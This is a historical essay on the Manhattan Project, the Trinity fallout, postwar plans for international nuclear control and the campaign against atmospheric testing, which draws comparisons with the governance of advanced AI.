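A few weeks before the Trinity test, the Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed them. The National Security Archive (2024), a research organisation, includes their memorandum in its collection of declassified documents on the test.

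The Los Alamos doctors drew up a plan for monitoring radiation and evacuating towns, and one of them, James Nolan, took it to Groves for approval. Groves asked whether Nolan was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper owner. An evacuation would send trucks and military police into small towns, and reporters might notice. Warren eventually persuaded Groves to accept the plan.

Groves also worried that residents might sue, which favoured precautions. Radiation readings would be useful evidence in court. According to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history, his fear of legal liability led Army intelligence agents to map where everyone within 40 miles lived. The resulting plan was a compromise among safety, secrecy and liability. It allowed far higher exposures than workers were supposed to receive, as these figures from the National Security Archive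 show.

| Exposure | Roentgens |
|---|---|
| Accepted limit for one day | 0.1 |
| Most that anyone should receive at one time, in Nolan's plan | 5 |
| Hirschfelder and Magee's forecast for a person in the hours after the test | about 22 |
| Estimate for one ranch family in the two weeks after the test | 47 |
| Total at which Oppenheimer agreed to evacuate people | 60–100 |
| Total that Warren reported for a canyon near the site | 230 |

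A worker who received the full daily limit every day would have taken 600 to 1,000 days to reach the dose at which the Army would start moving people. The plan also considered only radiation from outside the body, and nobody was to measure what residents breathed in, ate or drank.

On the day of the test, a detachment of 144 men waited with 140 vehicles and enough food and shelter to support 450 people for two days. The planners had prepared press releases that blamed an exploding ammunition dump, and one release explained an evacuation as a precaution against leaking gas shells. Nobody told residents about the radiation, before the test or afterwards.

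The monitoring was partly improvised. Arthur Breslow, a radiation monitor, lost radio contact and had to drive through a valley full of radioactive dust to report his readings. He had forgotten his respirator, so he closed the car windows and breathed through a slice of bread. When he reached a radio, he heard that the count was rising quickly and an evacuation might begin at once. The readings then fell, and by early afternoon the detachment had stood down.

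Warren told Groves a few days later that no house his teams had checked had received a dangerous amount. But he called the dust "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band nearly 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and advised holding any later test where nobody lived within 150 miles. He was much franker in a private letter to Nolan, writing that if the wind had been steady, as they had originally planned, "we would have had a high mortality".

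### The people the survey missed

The Army's map of residents left out the Ratliffs, an elderly couple who lived with their grandson near the canyon with the highest readings. For days after the test, their ground and fence posts looked as if frost had settled on them. Rain that night washed some of the fallout into their drinking water. Friedell's staff were worried enough to ask Groves for legal advice, and he replied that there was nothing he could do.

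Louis Hempelmann, who headed the Los Alamos medical group, visited the Ratliffs several times and found them apparently healthy. He estimated that they had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, against a limit of 1.4 for that period. His staff sampled their water but apparently never mentioned a possible risk. Even if the Army had known about the family beforehand, it would not have moved them under its plan, because 47 roentgens was below the threshold for evacuation.

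Monitors visited neither a girls' camp at Ruidoso, which received significant fallout, nor the nearby Mescalero Apache reservation. Animals received more thorough attention than these people did, and the Army bought 75 of the worst affected of up to 600 cattle with radiation burns for study. Years later Hempelmann said that a few people had probably received too much radiation but nobody could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

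Several people foresaw the fallout and said so, so work on atmospheric ignition did not draw attention away from this nearer harm. The war schedule and secrecy took priority over the residents' safety. Groves treated the fallout as something that might expose the project, and warning the people downwind would have exposed it.

Fear of lawsuits was an unreliable substitute for concern about health. Because of it, the doctors got a monitoring system that Groves might otherwise have refused. But it also gave officials a reason not to tell a family like the Ratliffs what they had found, since people who don't know they have been exposed are unlikely to sue.

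### Measuring the harm

The same mixture of motives shaped the research that followed. In 1948 scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, began studying the contaminated land with money from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army. Joseph Hamilton, the doctor who proposed the work, said it would prepare the government for legal claims and, more importantly to him, help predict what would happen if an accident or attack contaminated a large area.

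The first survey covered about 1,130 square miles and found no significant immediate danger outside the crater. But a 1951 report referred to "many potential long term insidious hazards". By 1957 the researchers had concluded that the contaminated area was larger than they had thought and that plutonium in the soil was not noticeably declining. Most of these reports were unclassified, but officials restricted access to them for years, so they did little to help the people who lived on the land.

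A 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, found that radiation in some public areas after the Trinity test reached 10,000 times the level now allowed. The researchers would not estimate how many people it harmed, because nobody had worked out how much radioactive material residents had swallowed or inhaled.

The National Cancer Institute later tried to fill this gap by reconstructing the doses that New Mexicans probably received and projecting how many extra cancers would follow. According to the National Security Archive, the institute found that fallout could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people living in the state in 1945, but 0.3% of all cancers. The thyroid is especially vulnerable because it collects iodine, including the radioactive iodine in fallout. More than 70% of the extra cases would have been in five counties.

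These are projections from estimated doses, and they cannot show whether fallout caused any particular person's cancer. New Mexico had roughly half a million people in 1945. If between a third and two-fifths of them eventually developed cancer, 0.3% of the cases would be about 500 to 600 people. That is a serious toll for a single test over thinly populated land, and the project's doctors had foreseen the danger. But the bombing of Hiroshima alone killed far more people, and a nuclear war would kill more still. The comparison supports the view that war was the greater danger, although it does not justify leaving the Ratliffs uninformed.

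Compensation took much longer than the research. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which paid people who had become ill after living in certain areas downwind of nuclear tests, but it left out the people downwind of Trinity. That exclusion is hard to justify, because a recent study found that 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties had received more fallout than some counties elsewhere that the Act covered. Socorro County, where the test took place, ranked fifth in the country.

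The Senate passed a bill to include New Mexico, but House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed it and the House did not take it up. The Act lapsed in 2024. Congress revived the Act in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law, and this time included New Mexico. By then, anyone who had been an adult at the time of Trinity was at least 97. People who lived in the state during the years of atmospheric testing and later developed one of the listed cancers can now claim $100,000.

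## Secrecy, use of the bomb and international control, 1939–1946

General Groves kept the fallout from Trinity secret to protect the bomb project. But it was a scientist who first proposed secrecy about nuclear physics, partly, at first, to keep Nazi Germany from getting a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, realised in 1933 that neutrons might start a chain reaction in some element. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret.

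In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they thought the chain reaction would not work, suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for money and considered secrecy contrary to the spirit of science. They were right about the reactions he was then considering. Szilard had expected this response, and wrote that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

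### The attempt to stop publication

The discovery of fission in December 1938 made the danger much more plausible. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission research quiet. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for one. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the same misunderstanding at a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. AI developers thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety researchers thought it conservative to assume that it would be faster.

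In March 1939 experiments at Columbia showed that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the results, and Fermi, outvoted two to one, agreed to a delay. Szilard's circle then asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to delay publication too. Under the circle's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

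Joliot-Curie refused. His group believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and feared losing money for work on nuclear power if rivals published first. The request also seemed to come from a couple of refugees with little standing at Columbia, and Fermi had written to Paris in February without mentioning secrecy. On 22 April the group published its measurement of how many neutrons each fission releases. A week later Germany held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in its war office.

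Szilard had more success afterwards. He persuaded Fermi to withhold the finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists measured graphite badly and relied instead on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. It is uncertain how much the secrecy helped, because Soviet physicists published accurate graphite figures in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently missed them. In 1940 Szilard also got Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what turned out to be the route to plutonium.

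Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard's predictions were remarkably good, but his plan needed every capable laboratory to cooperate, and a single refusal was enough to defeat it.

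### The race with Germany

Szilard, who feared a German bomb, next warned the US government. He drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it in October. According to the Nuclear Museum, the letter asked for support for a large experiment to test whether a chain reaction was possible.

Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Grace and Ord both doubt that it had that much influence. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium, but the United States spent only about $15 million on the work in the first three years, compared with $1.8 billion in the next three. By Ord's account, the push came from Britain. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, but the head of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists.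 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied, and he and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley then pressed Washington to act.

The British project had itself started with a warning from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham who had fled the Nazis. In 1940 they worked out that a bomb might need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235. In a memorandum to the British government, five years before the Trinity test, they warned that wind would spread radioactive fallout and that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also wrote that Germany might be building one, that no shelter would protect people from it, and that the best reply would be a threat to use a similar bomb. They recommended starting work as soon as possible.

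Ord thinks it was reasonable to race Germany, given what the scientists knew. Germany started early and had enough industry to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But the Americans and British did surprisingly little to find out how far the Germans had got until after the D-Day landings of June 1944. An AI scientist writing in Scientific American points out that the German effort stopped in 1944 but the Manhattan Project carried on. By then the bomb had another purpose, to end the war with Japan. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

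### Bohr's appeals for openness

When Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, showed Roosevelt the British findings on the atomic bomb in 1941, the president decided to leave policy to a small political committee. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about nuclear policy came from the scientists.

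The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was famous enough to bypass the officials and meet Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of a postwar arms race and argued that only international control could prevent it. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations before using the bomb. He thought control would require a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons.

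Churchill rejected the idea outright. Accounts conflict on how Roosevelt reacted. Ord writes that Bohr convinced the president and that only Churchill stood in the way. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, by the AI governance researchers Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), says that Bohr left the meeting thinking he had made an impression, but that he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. This second account fits better with what followed, since Roosevelt never made the offer to Moscow.

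Ord argues that, in hindsight, the offer would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. It is unclear whether it would have prevented an arms race. Bush and James Conant gave the secretary of war a similar warning in September 1944. They thought other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could provoke a race with the Soviet Union.

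### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Szilard tried to see Roosevelt again. According to CERN Courier, he wanted the president to weigh the long-term consequences of using the bomb as well as its immediate military value, and Einstein wrote to help him get an appointment. Roosevelt died in April, but Szilard met James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard recalled Byrnes arguing that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

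Szilard and several colleagues at the Chicago laboratory also worked on the Franck Report of June 1945, named after the physicist James Franck. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb peacefully before using it on a Japanese city, and discussed how countries could control nuclear materials and check that others kept their promises. The question of a demonstration went to a panel of the scientists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, who considered many ways of persuading Japan to surrender without killing anyone and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

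The scientists disagreed about how dropping the bomb would affect the arms race. Most thought it would set a dangerous precedent, but Teller suggested in July that using one in war might make a later nuclear war less likely by showing people how terrible it was. Ord suspects that both effects were real and does not know which was stronger.

In a petition signed on 17 July, the day after Trinity, Szilard and 69 others asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to take the risk of an arms race into account. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard's first draft had opposed any use of the bomb. Many people at Oak Ridge were willing to sign, but the military stopped the petition there on the grounds that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. Truman never saw the petition. Ord thinks its main result was to encourage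 Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signers.

Truman warned Japan and demanded its unconditional surrender, but he did not mention a new weapon. The main argument for dropping the bomb was that an invasion would kill more people than the bombing would. Officials also hoped to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in controlling Japan. The bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima within five months.

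### Whether the warnings lost to the war

An essay in Common Dreams opposing a new Manhattan Project for AI says that atomic scientists raised concerns early and that wartime secrecy suppressed their dissent. This fairly describes what happened to the petition. It fits less well with Bohr, who made his case to both leaders in person, and with the idea of a demonstration, which was considered by scientists who understood it.

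The warnings also differed in subject. In 1939, scientists warned of a German bomb and called for more research. That suited a country preparing for war, but officials still took two years to act on the warning with any energy. In 1944 and 1945, when the country had already committed itself to the bomb, scientists warned of an arms race and called for restraint or for sharing secrets. Officials were much readier to listen to a scientist who wanted to help beat an enemy than to one who wanted to limit the weapon.

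The war took priority over both the warnings and local harms, so the warnings were not set aside because of concern about those harms. The obstacles to controlling the bomb remained after Japan's defeat, although for a few months officials took very ambitious plans seriously.

### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, to study international control. Oppenheimer did most of the drafting for the committee's consultants because the others knew little about atomic energy. The consultants started from the view that inspection alone would not be enough. A reactor can make electricity and plutonium at the same time, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended.

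The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that refined the ore. It would also have a monopoly on every activity with a military use, including research on weapons. Countries could run their own power stations under licence, with fuel that the authority had "denatured" to prevent its use in bombs. Denaturing cannot prevent this, though the consultants believed it could.

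Under such a system, a country that opened a secret mine or plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its facilities among several countries, so no country would have a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. The United States would hand over its plants, materials and bombs in stages, with the bombs last.

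Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch first made important changes to the plan, partly because he did not want merely to deliver other people's work. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

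| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry keeps them, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over at the last stage | Handed over at the last stage, after a survey of Soviet resources at the first | Destroyed within three months |
| If a country cheats or the system fails | Plants spread among countries, so that none gains a decisive lead | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Penalties under each country's own law, with the veto kept |

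### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of steps in Baruch's plan gave the Soviet Union good reason for suspicion. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. Baruch wanted them to disclose information about both at the start, while the United States kept making bombs. If the United States then pulled out, it would have given up almost nothing and learned the locations of Soviet facilities, which it could then have bombed.

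The argument over the veto was less important than either side made it seem. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote in the Security Council, as Acheson and Wallace both observed. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

A better American proposal would probably have failed too. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Historians know less about Soviet thinking than about American, so this judgement is somewhat uncertain. In December 1946 the UN commission backed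 Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it.

Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the failure. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who say that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent and that no rival will think such an arrangement for AI fair. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted rules may be much more achievable than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The UN's weaker nuclear agency, founded in 1957, took that partial approach and survived, but it did not stop the arms race that Bohr had feared.

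### A short period of openness to radical ideas

Zaidi and Dafoe are mainly interested in how such a plan became American policy at all. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted a serious proposal for an international body to own an entire industry. They think the bomb's power and the recent war made people willing to consider ideas that would normally have sounded naive. The United Nations was new, and the scientists had become celebrities and ran a well-organised campaign.

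The support was shallow, however. In a September 1945 poll, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought that other countries would soon have it anyway. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 turned many people against cooperation. By mid-1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the administration had lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. In 1947, even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to leave the talks.

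The public and most politicians took the danger seriously only after they had seen two cities destroyed, which may make the nuclear precedent hard to follow with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments may have to decide how to control a future technology without such a visible warning.

Secrecy also made officials too relaxed about the arms race. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested its first one four years after Hiroshima. He was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium, which critics could not examine because they did not know about it. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviets could find enough uranium, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly.

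Zaidi and Dafoe give one clear case in which attention to one problem reduced attention to another. In 1946 Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home, and the scientists campaigned hard on the question. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that the scientists put far more thought into this than into American plans for international control. As a result, they did not examine the Acheson–Lilienthal plan as critically as they might have. A political contest over the same technology drew their attention away, not concern about workers or rivers.

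Fear of catastrophe led some people to favour threats or war over cooperation. Several American generals and journalists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, called for the United States at least to threaten war. According to one listener, Russell reasoned that a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. The idea was never very practical, because the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and its public was tired of war. People who rank extinction above every other danger can similarly conclude that a rival's AI project should be stopped by threats or force.

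### How quickly the secrets leaked

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from the American public much better than from the Soviet Union. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British report on the bomb, which had been finished two months earlier. American chemists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and the Soviets learned in March 1943 that it could fuel a bomb. Ord estimates from cases like these that important ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

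Ord applies this to a plan for AI in which a developer first builds more powerful systems and leaves most safety work until just before the systems reach strong general intelligence. The plan relies on a long lead over competitors. If ideas leak as fast as they did from wartime laboratories with armed guards, rivals will be close behind and the developer will have almost no time to spare. Ord concludes that research on safety and control has to happen alongside research that makes AI more capable.

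One objection is that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many sympathisers in Western universities who spied out of conviction. Ord accepts some of this but replies that a belief in open technology might motivate people in the same way. A more serious difficulty is that even with leaked ideas, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and spying probably saved it only one or two years. In AI the gap could be shorter, because a thief who copies a finished model needs only enough compute to run it. Ord's conclusion about safety research therefore seems sound, even though the nuclear case shows a longer lead than he suggests.

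### Why the scientists kept building

Many people at AI companies think superintelligent AI might destroy civilisation, and they build it anyway. Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, looked for an explanation in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. One answer was that scientific discoveries are inevitable, so refusing to take part achieves nothing. Another was that the enemy would build the weapon first. Tallarita adds that governments wanted the bomb as a mark of national power, and concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible.

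The argument from inevitability is stronger for the science than for the weapon. After the discovery of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week. But of the five countries that worked on a bomb during the war, only the United States finished one, and Ord doubts it would have finished in time without British help. The fate of the British report in Washington shows that individual choices could change the bomb's date by a year or more.

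Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) goes further, arguing that the scientists had considerable influence and therefore moral and political responsibility for how the technology turned out. Their influence was uneven, though. Oliphant could speed up the project by talking to the right people, but a petition with 70 signatures never reached the president. AI researchers may be in a stronger position if they act before their employers and governments commit themselves.

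Tallarita's last reason is that people can understand a danger without quite believing it. Tallarita admits to feeling this way about AI. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, yet he did not think it likely. Tallarita's reason cannot explain everyone who worked on the bomb. The British physicist James Chadwick realised in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable. He began taking sleeping pills, and said in 1969 that he had not missed a night since. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

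## Fallout and the test ban, 1954–1986

By 1954 the arms race that Niels Bohr had warned about was well under way. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing hydrogen bombs, and both tested their weapons in the open air. At Trinity, the Army had hidden the fallout from the people living under it. Hydrogen bombs spread fallout too widely to hide, and public anger over the fallout helped produce the first treaty to restrain the two countries' nuclear competition.

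### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo, the first test in the Castle series, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, they had underestimated the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen in which 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. The usual explanation is that they expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing, but fast neutrons broke it up and made more fuel for fusion. The full account was still classified 60 years later, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

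The explosion left a crater a mile wide, and fallout reached inhabited islands. American officials blamed a change in the wind, but a 2013 US government study found that the blast itself, which resembled a volcanic eruption, had dumped the debris nearby. The largest bomb ever tested, a 50-megaton Soviet weapon, did much less harm through fallout in 1961 because its fireball never touched the ground.

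The United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. The islanders waited two days while radioactive debris fell on them, although Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later claimed that they had left immediately. Many people on Rongelap, 110 miles from the test, became seriously ill. In April the islanders' representatives asked the United Nations to stop the tests or at least ensure better precautions. Less than three months after the exposure, American officials called the suggestions reasonable but said there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects.

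The world learned of the accident from a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon*). It had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. The 23 crew members came home sick on 14 March. Later research put their exposure at 290 roentgens. The Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9. For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. US diplomats asked whether any of the crew had Communist connections, though none did.

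One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver disease that radiation may have made worse, but Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, are certain that radiation played a part. The United States gave his widow about $2,800 and later paid Japan $2 million. The Marshall Islanders exposed by Bravo received nothing until the mid-1960s.

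At the end of March, Strauss held a press conference to limit the damage, but alarmed the public by saying that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. Bravo therefore drew attention to both fallout and the danger of war. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that the Soviet Union might use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement.

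### How strontium-90 reached children

Bravo's immediate victims lived or worked within a few hundred miles of Bikini, but the finer debris from hydrogen bombs travelled around the world. Strontium-90 fell on pastures, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk while their bones and teeth were forming. De Chadarevian (2024) explains in *Collecting data on a global scale* that bone renews itself slowly and strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so it keeps irradiating the bone from within. Wartime experiments on animals had linked strontium-90 to leukaemia and bone cancer.

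The first large study of this danger came out of military planning for a nuclear war. Alvarez and Mangano write that the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how many weapons a country could explode, in tests or in war, before the fallout endangered humanity. In 1953 the commission began a secret survey, Project Sunshine, with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Researchers collected the bones of dead infants from several continents, mostly without the parents' knowledge. They found that strontium-90 had already reached widely separated places in similar amounts. Much of the early evidence about the harm fallout was already doing therefore came from research into a possible catastrophe.

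After Bravo, the Commission began to publish the data but continued to play down the danger. In 1955 the United Nations set up a scientific committee on radiation, partly to deflect demands from India and others for an immediate end to testing. The United States and Britain supplied about half the material for the committee's first report, in 1958. But members from countries that had no bombs and still received the fallout gradually gained more influence, and in its 1962 report the committee called for a final end to nuclear tests.

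### The St. Louis baby tooth survey

Researchers could measure strontium-90 well in bones, but bones were hard to get. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that they use milk teeth, which have a similar composition and fall out anyway. A milk tooth takes up most of its strontium while it is forming, about seven years before it falls out, so a collection of teeth from different years would show how exposure had changed.

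Kalckar wanted an international census of children's teeth. Instead, a group of residents and scientists in St. Louis, Missouri, took up the idea. They had founded the Committee for Nuclear Information that spring and decided, after some argument, to inform the public rather than campaign. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, 93 of the 185 founding members were women. A federal survey of five cities had found the most strontium-90 in St. Louis milk, which gave them a local reason to investigate. They had to start quickly because the teeth that children were then losing had formed before the hydrogen bomb tests and would provide a baseline.

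Volunteers collected teeth through schools, dentists, churches and scout groups, and each child received a button that read "I gave my tooth to science". A form sent with each tooth recorded when the child was born and lost the tooth, where the mother lived during pregnancy and the child in its first year, and what milk the child drank. Staff sorted the teeth by type, cleaned out decay and fillings, and crushed them in batches so that a laboratory could measure the strontium-90. They also examined bones and teeth from stillborn infants to check that levels in teeth were a good guide to levels in bones. The US Public Health Service paid for the analysis.

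Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in the journal *Science* in November 1961. They confirmed that teeth were a reliable measure and that strontium-90 was increasing. In 1963 the committee announced a thirtyfold rise since 1951. De Chadarevian gives a hundredfold rise between 1945 and 1964, a longer period that starts before any hydrogen bomb tests and includes the effects of very heavy testing in 1961 and 1962. *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023) reports that levels fell sharply after the test ban. Because the levels rose and fell with the tests, parents in Missouri could see that fallout from explosions thousands of miles away was reaching their children.

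The survey measured exposure and could not show how many children would become ill. Mangano and colleagues report that recent cancer death rates were higher in several areas with heavy fallout than in the states with the least. But areas also differ in smoking, income and much else, and the comparison is preliminary. The researchers hope to get stronger evidence from about 100,000 previously untested teeth by comparing those of people who later died of cancer with those of people who did not.

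The survey is more likely to have influenced the treaty of 1963 than President Eisenhower's decision to suspend testing. Its scientific advisers took the results to the Kennedy administration and testified in Congress, though by then the campaign against testing was several years old. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's decision, but the moratorium began in October 1958 and the survey's laboratory did not open until 1961.

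### The campaign against testing

Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. The next year Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. In 1957 Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, predicted that the tests already carried out would cause a million early deaths and serious defects in 200,000 children.

Pauling's figure now looks too high. About 6% of the world's people lived in the United States, so an even share of the million deaths would have been about 60,000. A 2001 US government study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests might have caused more than 11,000 American deaths. But the Atomic Energy Commission's position has held up much worse than Pauling's. It publicly denied that the tests harmed health, even as its own studies raised doubts about the food supply.

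The historian Paul Boyer describes the campaign in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). The campaign's most important organisation was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which introduced itself with a large newspaper advertisement in November 1957. SANE relied on famous supporters and access to politicians. One advertisement showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking down at a small girl, above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." A newer group, Women Strike for Peace, soon brought 50,000 women out to protest in 60 cities.

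These groups did not treat fallout and war as competing causes. SANE wanted to end the arms race as well as the tests, and thousands came to its 1960 rally in New York for that purpose. The film *On the Beach* (1959) combined the two fears. Its characters in Australia survive a nuclear war and then wait for the fallout to kill them. Eisenhower's head of civil defence complained to the cabinet that the film made people feel hopeless. Officials also worried that audiences might start to favour radical measures such as banning nuclear weapons.

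### What the polls measured

In The New York Review of Books in 1970, the journalist I. F. Stone argued that fallout moved people to act when the danger of war could not. Most people, he wrote, cannot imagine mass death and soon grow bored with predictions of it, but parents acted when strontium-90 meant that "the menace turned up in the baby's milk bottle". The polls only partly support this. The figures below come from Boyer, Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (2003), and The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War*.

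| Date | Question put to Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1954 | What worries you most? | 8% said war and other world problems |
| 1959 | What is the nation's most urgent problem? | 64% said war, especially nuclear war |
| August 1959 | Do you expect a world war within five years? | 19% said yes |
| Late 1959 | Should the pause in testing continue? | 77% said yes |
| September 1961 | Do you expect a world war within five years? | 53% said yes |
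| April 1963 | Do you expect a world war within five years? | 24% said yes |
| 1965 | What is the nation's most urgent problem? | 16% said war |

In 1959, at the height of the fallout scare, a large majority named war, not fallout, as the country's most urgent problem. Yet few expected a war soon, and when a pollster asked about personal worries in 1954, hardly anyone mentioned war. People can consider a danger extremely important without expecting it or thinking about it much from day to day. Some polls asked about war and fallout together, so the two fears can't be separated in the results. About 1961, for example, Gallup asked how fear of "nuclear war or fallout" had affected people's outlook, and 30% described a general dread.

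Fallout was probably easier to campaign about than the danger of war, because governments could end it by stopping the tests and war had no comparably simple remedy. According to Boyer, opposition to testing fell when relations with the Soviet Union worsened and rose again when they improved. Fear of the Soviet Union therefore weakened the campaign by making the weapons seem more necessary.

### Why the treaty came in 1963

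Public opinion was affecting policy by 1958. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in Foreign Policy In Focus, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Eisenhower that further tests would bring slight military gains and larger political losses. The Soviet Union increased the pressure in March by announcing that it would stop testing. That summer, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The moratorium and formal negotiations began that autumn.

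The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union saw such visits as spying. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. By early 1963 he was offering two or three inspections a year while the Americans wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy would have considered five or six.

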